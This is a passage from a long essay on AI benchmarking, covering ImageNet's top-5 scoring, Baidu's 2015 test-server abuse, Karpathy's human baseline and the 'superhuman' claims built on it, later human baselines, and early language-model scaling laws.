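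His defence is weaker for current language models because their makers train them on so much internet text that it may include the test. Orr and Kang mention that one widely used training collection contained examples from GLUE. Reusing a test set affects all competitors in roughly the same way, but contamination can help one model and not another, which makes even the ranking unreliable. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) points to the trouble examiners take to keep tests such as the SAT fair, and calls for a single, continually updated framework with quality control instead of relying on goodwill. Pallett's office did part of this in 1988, when it withheld recordings for later tests and made everyone use the same scoring software.

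### What concentrated evaluation may lose

In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask what disappears when one way of judging research dominates all the others, though they do not think benchmarking was a mistake. Their central idea is exaptation, a biological term for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another. For example, small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. Similarly, graphics processors were built for drawing images but turned out to be ideal for training neural networks. An idea has to survive until its new use appears, and they argue that benchmarks make that harder for ideas that do not score well immediately.

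The history of neural networks is the best evidence that benchmarks can lead researchers to neglect methods that later succeed. Around 2000, a method called support vector machines outperformed neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers moved to it. A 1997 design for networks that handle sequences attracted little attention for a decade but later powered voice assistants. Neural networks for translation also existed in 1997 but did not win on benchmarks until about 2014, when there was enough computing power and data.

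All of these ideas survived, however. Benchmarks may have delayed them, but they also revived the ideas quickly once they worked, and it is unclear whether reviewers arguing about theory would have been more patient. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can point to the innovations that were lost. They compare this to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison gives a reason to keep some variety, but it doesn't establish how much is worth funding.

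Their other argument is about safety. The answer to whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on who is judging, but people still have to work out the standards for calling a system safe, interpretable or aligned with human values. A benchmark for such a quality may only speed up progress toward whichever definition somebody published first. This seems right, although the contrast with older research is less sharp than they make it. Researchers spent years raising their scores on "general language understanding", which had no agreed definition either.

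Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences judge papers by several standards in parallel, so that an original idea with a mediocre score could still be accepted. They also propose choosing partly by lottery among papers of nearly equal merit. They want researchers to treat criticism of benchmarks as proper research, partly because governments are starting to build benchmarks into AI regulation. *The Standards Metaphor*, a law review article, describes evaluation as a popular way to govern generative AI and warns that its metrics sound objective but are often ill-defined. Once a bad benchmark is written into law, it can't be dropped just because enough researchers lose interest in it, since a legislature would have to amend the law.

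## How ImageNet came to be scored by top-5 error

Most computer vision researchers came to accept neural networks because of one contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Programs had to name what was in a photograph. The organisers scored them by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matched the label. They allowed five guesses because they could not afford to label everything in each picture. By 2015 large companies were competing over tenths of a percentage point.

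### Building the dataset

ImageNet took its name and its categories from WordNet, a database of over 145,000 English words. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into sets and arranges the sets in a tree, in which a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. Princeton Engineering recounts that Christiane Fellbaum, who had spent twenty years helping to build WordNet, told the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li about it after the two became neighbours in 2007. Li wanted photographs for most of its nouns.

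*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the organisers' own account of how they built ImageNet. They searched for the names of each category on several image search engines. Each search returned at most about a thousand pictures, so they added variants such as "whippet dog" and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to tick the pictures that matched the category. Several people saw each picture, and it entered the dataset if a convincing majority ticked it. The number of votes needed depended on the category, so a picture for "Burmese cat" might need five and one for "cat" fewer. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories.

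The challenge used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million pictures for training. From 2011 it had 100,000 test pictures, whose labels the organisers kept hidden. They modelled the challenge on PASCAL VOC, a contest with only 20 categories. In the first year they drew the categories at random and then removed the obscure ones. In 2011 they changed 321 of them because a new task required programs to draw a box around the object, which is hard for a category like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 more with breeds of dog, to test finer distinctions, and they did not change the list again.

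### Why five guesses

When workers ticked a picture under "strawberry", the organisers learned only that it contained a strawberry, not what else was in it. Asking about all 1,000 categories for each of the 100,000 test pictures would have taken 100 million yes-or-no questions. The organisers later labelled every object for a smaller task with 200 categories, but they calculated that asking every question about 60,000 pictures would take 80 times as much effort as giving 150,000 pictures one label each. So they saved work by asking broad questions first, such as whether the picture showed any animal.

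Each picture in the main task had one label. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also shows an apple. A program limited to one guess could recognise both fruits, name the apple and be marked wrong. The researchers therefore allowed up to five guesses per picture and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the label.

Suppose picture i has the label C_i and the program's guesses are c_i1 to c_i5. Let d be 0 when a guess matches the label and 1 when it does not. Over N pictures,

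top-5 error = (1/N) Σ_i min_j d(c_ij, C_i)

Taking the minimum error over the five guesses counts only the best one. Top-1 error counts only the program's most confident guess. The organisers also tried a hierarchical error, which replaces the 0 or 1 with the height, in the WordNet tree, of the lowest category that includes both the guess and the label. Mistaking one breed of dog for another therefore adds much less error than mistaking a dog for a container ship.

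Here are three made-up pictures, scored with a small made-up tree in which a breed has height 0, "dog" 1, "animal" 2 and "thing" 3.

| Label | Guesses, most confident first | Top-1 | Top-5 | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | apple, strawberry, lemon, fig, bowl | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Norwich terrier | five other breeds of terrier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Container ship | container ship, crane, lorry, pier, tugboat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
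| Average | | 67% | 33% | 0.33 |

If the program's five guesses for the terrier had all been kinds of ship, its hierarchical cost on that picture would have risen from 1 to 3, and the other two scores would not have changed.

Russakovsky and colleagues report that all three measures ranked the contestants in the same order, so from 2012 they used only top-5, which they considered the simplest and the best suited to the dataset. The matching rankings are a good reason to use one measure in a contest, which only has to find the winner, but they don't support any particular interpretation of the error rate. The program in the table has an error rate of 67% or 33%, depending on a rule that the organisers chose partly to save money.

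Top-5 scoring also inflates accuracy when a picture contains just one object, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out. If a program's first guess for a picture of a lone strawberry is "apple" and its second is "strawberry", top-5 error does not count the mistake.

### The 2012 result

The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures and had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across a picture and learns from examples what the filters should detect. Their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes the network, which had 60 million parameters. It won with an error of 16.4%, and the University of Tokyo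 came second with 26.2%.

People often quote the result as 15.3% against 26%. The Toronto team got 15.3% with a version trained on extra ImageNet pictures, so 16.4% is the fairer figure. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in a review of deep learning that the network managed to "almost halve the error rate" and set off the rapid adoption of deep learning in computer vision. The reduction was 42% using the 15.3% figure and 37% using 16.4%. The journalist Dave Gershgorn, quoted in Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet*, wrote that if the AI boom had a single starting event, it was the announcement of these results. Looking back, Li gives more of the credit to the choice of problem, which she calls a "north star" for the field.

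Other researchers certainly changed course quickly. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a survey, reports that the number of entrants using graphics processors rose from 4 in 2012 to 110 in 2014. (These must be entries and not teams, since only 36 teams took part in 2014.)

Top-5 error made the Toronto team's 2012 lead easy to report, but any sensible measure would have shown it. The team also won the task of drawing a box around the object, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for the runner-up, although its method for placing the boxes was weaker than the runner-up's. Its ten-point lead in classifying 100,000 pictures was also far too large to be luck, since Russakovsky and colleagues put the margin of error on either team's score at about half a point or less, even at 99.9% confidence.

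The organisers plotted each year's winner on a chart, and others copied the idea. The survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) introduces its version as "the success story of deep learning techniques".

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
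| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% |

The chart compares years in which the test differed, a mild form of the problem that Desrosières saw in two centuries of French wages. Before 2012 the categories changed from year to year, and the organisers defended the comparison by arguing that the number of categories and pictures had stayed about the same. This seems reasonable for a drop in error as large as the one in 2012, especially as the new dog breeds probably made the test harder. From 2012 to 2014 even the test pictures were the same.

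### Competing for tenths of a point

Google's 6.7% error in 2014 was close to the 5.1% that one trained person had scored, and early in 2015 several companies tried to get below that figure. When Microsoft announced its result, it compared it with the 5.33% that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had just claimed. According to *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015), Microsoft reached 4.94% in February, Google 4.82% the same month, and Baidu 4.58% in May. The paper, which is Baidu's own, opens with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov and says that chess had been a matter of computing power and that "history is repeating itself".

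Google beat Microsoft by 120 pictures out of 100,000, and Baidu beat Google by 240. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test pictures by hand, they found five wrong labels, which implies more than 300 in the whole set. The ranking also depended on what each company had entered. All three had averaged the answers of several networks. With one network each, Microsoft had a lower error rate than Google, 5.71% against 5.82%.

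The rules allowed averaging, and its use shows how far people would go for a better score. Baidu combined six networks and tested each picture at several sizes and in mirror image. Its best single network had an error of 5.40%, and this extra work lowered the error by 0.8 of a percentage point. The Netflix Prize had also gone to a combination of many algorithms.

### Baidu's thirty accounts

Between contests, researchers could submit answers up to twice a week to a server that scored them against the hidden labels. On May 19, 2015, the organisers posted a notice on ImageNet (2015) saying that one group had used multiple accounts to get around this limit. They noted that new results now often drew attention from industry and the popular press. In a second notice two weeks later, they identified the group as Baidu's. From November 28, 2014, to May 13, 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts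 to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit for that period was about 48. The organisers said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the company not to submit results for twelve months.

Baidu apologised for a "mistake" and promised a review. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* reports that the review found a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. VentureBeat identified him as Ren Wu, the first author of *Deep Image*. According to *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), Wu felt that he had kept to the rules because his team had five people. That would allow ten submissions a week, which is enough to cover the total of 200 but not the 40 made in five days, and a team of five would not need 30 accounts.

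According to the notice, extra submissions help in two ways. A team can submit many similar versions and report the luckiest, and it can use the scores to decide what to build next. One can estimate the first effect. If 200 versions were equally good and their mistakes were unrelated, the luckiest would beat the average by about 0.18 points on 100,000 pictures. Similar networks fail on many of the same pictures, so the real gain from luck was probably smaller. Luck could still account for part of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google, but not for its two-point lead over the 2014 winner. Nobody outside Baidu can say how much it gained from using the scores to decide what to build next.

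The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* considered the affair overblown, arguing that the important advance had come in 2012 and that every leading entry since then derived from the Toronto network. This seems scientifically right, but the affair is still useful evidence of reactivity because it shows how much a quarter of a point mattered to a company. The BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* quotes Wu as saying that the firm was "leading the race in computer intelligence". The BBC called the result a win in a competition, although Baidu had only used the test server. AIwire (2015) quotes a researcher at Tsinghua University who complained that "everything was done just to gain a higher score."

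### Back to one guess

By 2017 the best top-5 error was below 3%, according to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, and the contest's entrants were turning to harder tasks such as finding every object in a picture. Researchers who kept using the 1,000 categories came to rely on top-1 error, which left more room for improvement. The best network of 2018 was right on 96% of pictures with five guesses and 83% with one.

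The switch also made the field's progress look much faster than it would have by top-1 error. On the 2010 test pictures, the Toronto network had a top-1 error of 39.7% and a top-5 error of 18.9%. Two years after its win, a single network from Oxford had 24.4% and 7.1% on a later set. Top-5 error had fallen by 62% and top-1 error by only 39%, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of pictures differ.

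When researchers returned to top-1, they also brought back the problem of the strawberry and the apple. Each picture still had only one label, so some correct answers counted as errors.

### New photographs, lower scores

By then researchers had tested their networks on the same pictures for most of a decade, and many suspected that the scores were partly inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this by building a new test set in the same way as the old one (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same years as the originals, and had at least ten Mechanical Turk workers look at each. They recorded each picture's "selection frequency", the share of workers who ticked it, and chose 10,000 pictures whose frequencies matched those of the originals.

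Every network did worse. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 83% to 72% with one guess and from 96% to 90% with five, about the level of the 2013 winner, so five years of progress seemed to have vanished. But the networks stayed in almost the same order. A straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than the others did, since each point gained on the old pictures corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their networks to the old pictures, the newest networks should have lost the most. The ranking became unreliable only at the top. The network ranked first on the old pictures came third on the new ones and the fourth came first, but both classified 72.2% of the new pictures correctly.

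Recht and colleagues also made two easier test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures by choosing ones that more workers had ticked.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Ticked by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Most often ticked | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

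All three sets had correct labels, yet top-5 accuracy varied by ten points depending on which set was used. That is more than the eight-point gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding the Toronto network and a few small ones built to match it. A program's accuracy score, such as 96%, therefore depends heavily on how clear the photographs are, but a program that beats another on one set of photographs usually beats it on others too.

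Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matched set did not really match the original. They explain why with two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of ordinary coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the ordinary coins that landed heads each time, the two groups have identical records, but another ten flips would tell them apart. Flickr pictures are on average less clear than ImageNet's, so when one gets a high score from ten workers, the score is often due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the pictures to 40 workers each, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

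This reflects well on the networks, which had lost points mostly because the new pictures were harder. It gives less support to treating the score as an absolute amount, because a careful team trying to reproduce the test had accidentally made it several points harder.

### Mistakes that were not mistakes

Tsipras and colleagues checked the original labels by asking people to identify every object they could see in 10,000 of the pictures, using short lists of plausible labels. More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories. In nearly a third of those, most people thought the main object was not the labeled one.

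Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was over ten points lower on pictures with several objects than on the rest. The difference almost disappeared when they accepted the name of any object in the picture. Top-1 error therefore makes programs look worse than they are. But even when people thought another object more prominent, the programs picked the official label more often than they would have by choosing among the objects at random. Given a picture of a soldier in a spiked helmet, a program may answer "pickelhaube" where most people would answer "military uniform". It has probably learned that ImageNet's pictures of pickelhaubes usually include uniforms, while its pictures of uniforms seldom include pickelhaubes. A high score therefore partly reflects what a program has learned about how people put the dataset together.

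*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined every mistake that one of the best networks made on a set of 20,000 pictures. Earlier researchers had given these pictures multiple labels, and by those labels the network had made 676 mistakes. A panel of five experts reviewed them all. The network had labelled one picture a taxi, which was not among the picture's accepted labels. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and decided that the network was right. In total, the panel concluded that 298 of the 676 supposed mistakes, or 44%, were correct answers, unclear cases or the fault of the label. This raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

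The other 378 mistakes were real, and about 40% of them were ones that hardly any person would make, such as taking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. So the score understated how often the network was right but also hid some very strange errors. The hierarchical error that the organisers dropped in 2012 was meant to distinguish errors like these from milder ones.

These findings most undermine comparisons between the best programs. When nearly half of the remaining mistakes are doubtful, a lead of a few tenths of a point may only mean that one program is better at predicting the labels. The ranking is more reliable over a wider range of accuracy. Peychev, Müller and colleagues, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of 962 networks by type and severity. They found that severe errors were a much smaller share of the mistakes made by networks with higher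 top-1 accuracy, and concluded that top-1 understates performance but is still worth reporting.

### The workers and the categories

Some 49,000 people in 167 countries sorted ImageNet's candidate pictures between 2008 and 2010, typically at about 50 a minute. Critical historians of the dataset object that the papers celebrating it treat accumulating data as good in itself and largely omit this labour. Russakovsky and colleagues do discuss the workers, but mainly as a source of error, writing that if a question was at all ambiguous, "workers found it and accuracy suffered."

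The label studies partly support the historians. Tsipras and colleagues trace many of the bad labels to the task the organisers set. Workers saw one proposed label at a time and did not know the other 999. Somebody who sees a small brown terrier under the heading "Norwich terrier" will reasonably tick it, without knowing that the dataset has 24 kinds of terrier. In such cases the label in effect came from the search engine.

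The historians also question whether computation can settle what pictures mean, and ImageNet's categories show why. WordNet records how English words relate to each other, and its distinctions are not always visible in a photograph. ImageNet has separate categories for "African elephant" and "tusker", which means any animal with tusks. Peychev and colleagues accept "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant" but not the reverse, because a tusker could be a boar. The choice of categories also determines which abilities count most towards the score. Each category has the same number of test pictures, and 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so 12% of the score that came to stand for machine vision depends on recognising dog breeds.

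## One annotator's score and the claim that machines had passed people

Andrej Karpathy, whose score became the standard human baseline for ImageNet, also had trouble with dog breeds. In 2014 he was a doctoral student at Stanford who shared an office with the challenge's organisers. He saw that Google's winning network, GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.7%, and wondered how well a person would do. His own error rate was 5.1%. Within six months, companies whose programs had beaten Karpathy's score were announcing that those programs had surpassed humans.

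### How Karpathy became the baseline

Karpathy originally planned for other people to take the test. In his blog post *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), he recalls that he thought of using Mechanical Turk, then of paying undergraduates, and then held a labelling party for his laboratory. Even friends who had worked on the challenge found it extremely hard to choose from 1,000 categories. He built an easier version that used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100, but people still overlooked categories and got 13% to 15% of the pictures wrong. He decided that the most efficient way to get close to GoogLeNet's accuracy was to train himself.

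His web page showed each picture next to the full list of categories, with similar categories grouped together and 13 example photographs beside each. He practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 drawn at random from the test set. Each picture took about a minute, although a picture of a dog could take several. He enjoyed only the first 200 or so. A second annotator practised on 100 pictures, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%.

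The 5.1% came from the most determined person available, after others had done much worse. Choosing that person was a sensible way to find out whether anybody could still beat the machine, but the score is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

### How uncertain the figures are

Russakovsky and colleagues, whose paper includes Karpathy's experiment, give a third human figure. It covers the 204 pictures that both annotators labelled and counts a picture as correct if either of them got it right. The 95% ranges below are calculated from the number of errors and account only for chance in which pictures were sampled.

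| Human figure | Errors | Error rate | 95% range | GoogLeNet, same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | 76 of 1,500 | 5.1% | 4.1% to 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 31 of 258 | 12.0% | 8.6% to 16.6% | 5.8% |
| Either of the two | 5 of 204 | 2.4% | 1.1% to 5.6% | 4.9% |

Karpathy's lead over GoogLeNet is fairly solid. He was right on 72 pictures that the network got wrong, and wrong on 46 that it got right, a split that chance would produce about one time in fifty. The second annotator lost to GoogLeNet just as clearly. The combined figure looks best for people, but it compares only five errors with GoogLeNet's ten, and two of those five pictures probably had the wrong official label. It is also generous to the pair, who get ten guesses between them and never have to agree on an answer. Still, the companies combined several networks, so it is reasonable to ask what several people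 could do.

The claim that machines had passed people rested on a much smaller gap. On 1,500 pictures, the 4.94% error rate that Microsoft announced in February 2015 would produce 74 errors, two fewer than Karpathy made. Google's and Baidu's slightly lower error rates are also within Karpathy's margin of error. He would have had to label over 70,000 pictures, about 1,200 hours' work at his usual pace, to shrink that margin to the size of Microsoft's lead. By December, machines had clearly passed Karpathy, because the winning error rate was 3.6%, which is below his margin of error.

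Machines had passed other people earlier. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people tried Karpathy's web page and had a median error of 19%. The Toronto network beat that in 2012, and the 2013 winner's 11.7% was slightly better than the second annotator's score. No machine had beaten the combined figure of 2.4% by the end of 2015. Machines therefore passed people in 2012, 2013, 2015 or later, depending on who is chosen for the comparison.

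The error rates also don't show how different the mistakes were. Of Karpathy's 76 errors, 28 came from fine distinctions between similar things, mostly animals, and 18 from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet made only seven errors of the first kind. It missed about 22 objects because they were small or thin, such as an ant on a stem, while Karpathy missed none for that reason. Photo filters that change a picture's colours were involved in 13 of the network's errors and one of his. He would probably have won by more if the test had included fewer dog breeds.

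### How one annotator became "humans"

The Microsoft team published its result in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). In the text, the team accurately described the human baseline as the work of one well-trained annotator who used a special interface and 1,500 pictures. They also warned that beating this score on one dataset did not mean that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Their program still got 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights wrong, and they wrote that machines made obvious errors on everyday objects that any person would recognise.

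Other accounts soon left out the details about the annotator. Later that month, Google researchers Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) described their result in *Batch Normalization* as "exceeding the accuracy of human raters", in the plural. Microsoft's press announcement said that "humans have achieved an estimated 5.1 percent error rate". The company blog Interactive Powers reprints a passage from *The Economist* stating that "for humans, the average is 95%" and that machines surpassed humans for the first time in 2015. Karpathy's score was now being presented as an average, although nearly everyone else who tried the task had done far worse.

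The warning about machine vision survived better in later accounts. Microsoft's announcement quoted it at length, and Jian Sun, one of the researchers, explained that people easily tell a sheep from a cow, while computers are better at telling one breed of sheep from another. Futurism's *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans — and Google* also quoted the warning. Johnson (2015), in *Deep learning algorithms compete at ImageNet challenge*, was less cautious, opening the report with chess, poker and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as games that computers had already won and writing of image recognition, "Check that one off the list, too."

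These few articles can't show how the press as a whole behaved, but they omitted facts about the human side of the comparison more often than cautions about the machine side. AI Impacts, which tracks when machines pass human levels, kept more of both. It used 5.1% as its level for trained people and labelled 2015 "superhuman", but added that nobody knows how well a highly talented and well-trained person could do, because labelling ImageNet isn't a popular activity.

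Karpathy tried to correct the impression. In February 2015 he added a note to his post: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." People make fewer errors with more training and effort. He was one point on that curve, and his less patient colleagues, with error rates of up to 15%, were another. He guessed that a team of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, and admitted that this account was less exciting than a single number. On his website, he now mentions that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet".

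### Five labellers and a second set of pictures

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Because some pictures have more than one correct label, three of the researchers first spent three months reviewing every answer that 72 networks had given for about 40,000 pictures from the original ImageNet and the new test sets that Recht and colleagues had built. They judged 182,597 answers, then counted a guess as correct if it matched any label they had accepted. This let them score people and networks on a single guess without penalising anyone for naming the apple when the official label was the strawberry beside it.

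Five people then trained for the test, using 3,000 other pictures, practice sessions on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, and the team's 400-page labelling guide. A dog show judge with twenty years' experience helped with the hardest breeds. During the test, the five could look at 100 example pictures per category, compared with Karpathy's 13. Each labelled a shuffled mix of 1,000 original pictures and 1,000 new ones, which took a median of 36 hours.

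| | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% |

On the original pictures, the best network beat two of the five people, roughly tied with a third and lost to the other two. On the new pictures, all five people did better than the network, although labeller A's lead was within the margin of error. Shankar and colleagues put their labellers 3 to 9 percentage points ahead of the networks of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Their test was stricter than Karpathy's and their labellers were better prepared, so the result does not show that his figure was wrong. These changes put the date when machines caught up about five years later.

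The people's scores hardly changed between the two sets of pictures, while the networks lost 5 to 8 points. This complicates Engstrom and colleagues' explanation that most of the networks' losses came from less clear pictures, because trained people who took their time could apparently cope with those pictures. With 1,000 pictures in each set, a person's true accuracy could have dropped by a point or two undetected, but probably not by as much as the networks' did.

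All five labellers were co-authors of the study, because the team thought it would be hard to get anyone else to put in the time. Three of them had already seen the test pictures while reviewing the labels, but then stayed away from the data for six months. Memory probably didn't decide the result, since labellers D and E had seen none of the pictures and both beat the best network. The labellers also helped decide which answers counted as correct, which is a more awkward problem. They tried to limit the bias by hiding their own answers from themselves and mixing in answers from networks.

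The pattern of errors was much like Karpathy's. All five people got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of them dogs and one a monkey. The 72 networks all failed on 27 pictures, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup or a nail. Shankar and colleagues said more training could raise the human scores, and they expected networks to improve as well. By 2022 the network that Vasudevan and colleagues examined was 97.9% accurate after expert review. That is higher than any of the five people scored, although the pictures and the reviewers were different.

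### Baselines for later models

Benchmark makers kept using human baselines when they began testing language models, including models that answer questions about pictures. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the reports that introduced 101 picture-question benchmarks. Of these reports, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score without saying how many people had taken the test. Only one report mentioned a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution, so readers usually cannot tell what the test-takers could see.

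They then measured how much such details matter. They gave 960 questions from ten benchmarks to 153 people, most of them recruited online. Each person saw some pictures for 80 milliseconds, about long enough to get the gist but not to look around, and others for as long as they liked. In both cases, the question sometimes came before the picture and sometimes after it. To make the benchmarks comparable, they reduced every question in the main experiment to two possible answers.

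| Picture shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% |
| As long as wanted | After the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as wanted | Before the picture | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat the human score in the first row, and six beat the one in the last. The six included Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, while many of the others were small or several years old. A lab could claim superhuman results for several more models by rushing the people it tested, and readers of most benchmark reports would not be able to tell.

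Some published human scores were much higher than Kang and colleagues could reproduce. On V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large pictures, the published score was 98.95%, but their participants scored only 60.6% in the best condition, compared with 50% for guessing. This was probably because participants could not enlarge the pictures, and some details were too small to make out on their screens. For V*, the new baseline is therefore probably the less fair measure of what people can see. Kang and colleagues say their figures should not count as a ceiling on human ability, and recommend that benchmarks of this type let people zoom in.

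Some benchmark makers borrow their human baselines from older research. *CogArena* (2026), which gives AI agents interactive experiments from psychology, takes nearly all its human figures from published studies, and nobody has yet taken its own versions of the tasks. The paper documents this for each task. It says that its pictures in a visual recognition task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so the comparison probably favors the machines. The Decoder reports that about 38% of the benchmarks in one review reused material from human tests or other existing sources. Reusing school exam questions raises a similar problem, because an exam that forbids calculators uses easy numbers and so reveals little about how a model handles harder ones.

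*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), a position paper, finds that a "surprising number" of other benchmarks claim to measure human-like performance without any human data. People who were given questions from common benchmarks often disagreed with the official answers. The paper recommends using people's responses as the correct answers. That makes sense for a claim that a machine behaves like a person, but less for a claim that it is as good as one. If most people mistake a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier, a program that makes the same mistake is more human-like but still wrong.

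### What a baseline is good for

There is a good case for publishing even a rough human score. An error rate of 6.7% means little to someone who has never seen the test, and perfection is the wrong comparison when some of the labels are faulty. Karpathy faced the same faulty labels as GoogLeNet, so his score gave some idea of what was achievable. He also spent at least 25 hours on dull work that few others would have done. If reviewers had insisted on a large representative sample, ImageNet would probably have had no human baseline in 2014. By the end of 2015, machines had error rates well below his, so his score was not misleading about the general direction.

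The smaller the gap between human and model scores, the better the human baseline has to be. If a model makes a tenth as many errors as the people tested, it hardly matters whether there were five of them or fifty, or whether they were a little tired. When the scores are close, as in February 2015, these details can change the result. A weak baseline therefore leaves a narrow comparison undecided, and since correcting it may favour either side, it is not evidence that today's systems are below human level.

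The people tested also have to match the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposed framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and giving them the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine. Such a sample would suit a claim about ordinary adults, and on ImageNet it would have done far worse than Karpathy. A claim that a model can replace a radiologist should be tested against radiologists using their normal equipment. The same questions about whom to test and under what conditions arise when researchers measure how long people take on a task instead of how often they are right.

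Most of the remaining requirements concern reporting, which takes little work compared with running the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the uncertainty in the human score and any important differences between the people's test and the model's. Relevant conditions include pay, such as a bonus for doing well, because people with no reason to try may score below their ability. In this field, errors in either direction can be harmful. A model may look more dangerous than it is if the experts in the baseline were poorly motivated, or safer if they had better tools than the model.

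## From language-model loss to compute thresholds in law

A human baseline shows how a finished model compares with people, but developers also wanted to know how good a model would be before they paid to train it. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that they could forecast a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) from its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. By the end of 2023, officials in Washington and Brussels were using training compute to decide which models governments should watch.

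### The 2020 power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. They also varied the networks' shape, the length of the passages they read and the amount of text they processed at each step. Shape hardly mattered, and a network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss depended mainly on the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute. When the developer divides the compute between model and text in the best way, the loss is

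L = (C_c / C)^0.050

C is the compute, and C_c is a constant that the team estimated from its results. The formula is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a drop of about 11%. The table applies the formula to four amounts of compute, measured in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The last two rows use more compute than the team had used to train any model.

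| Compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Predicted perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |

The progress is steady but expensive, since halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

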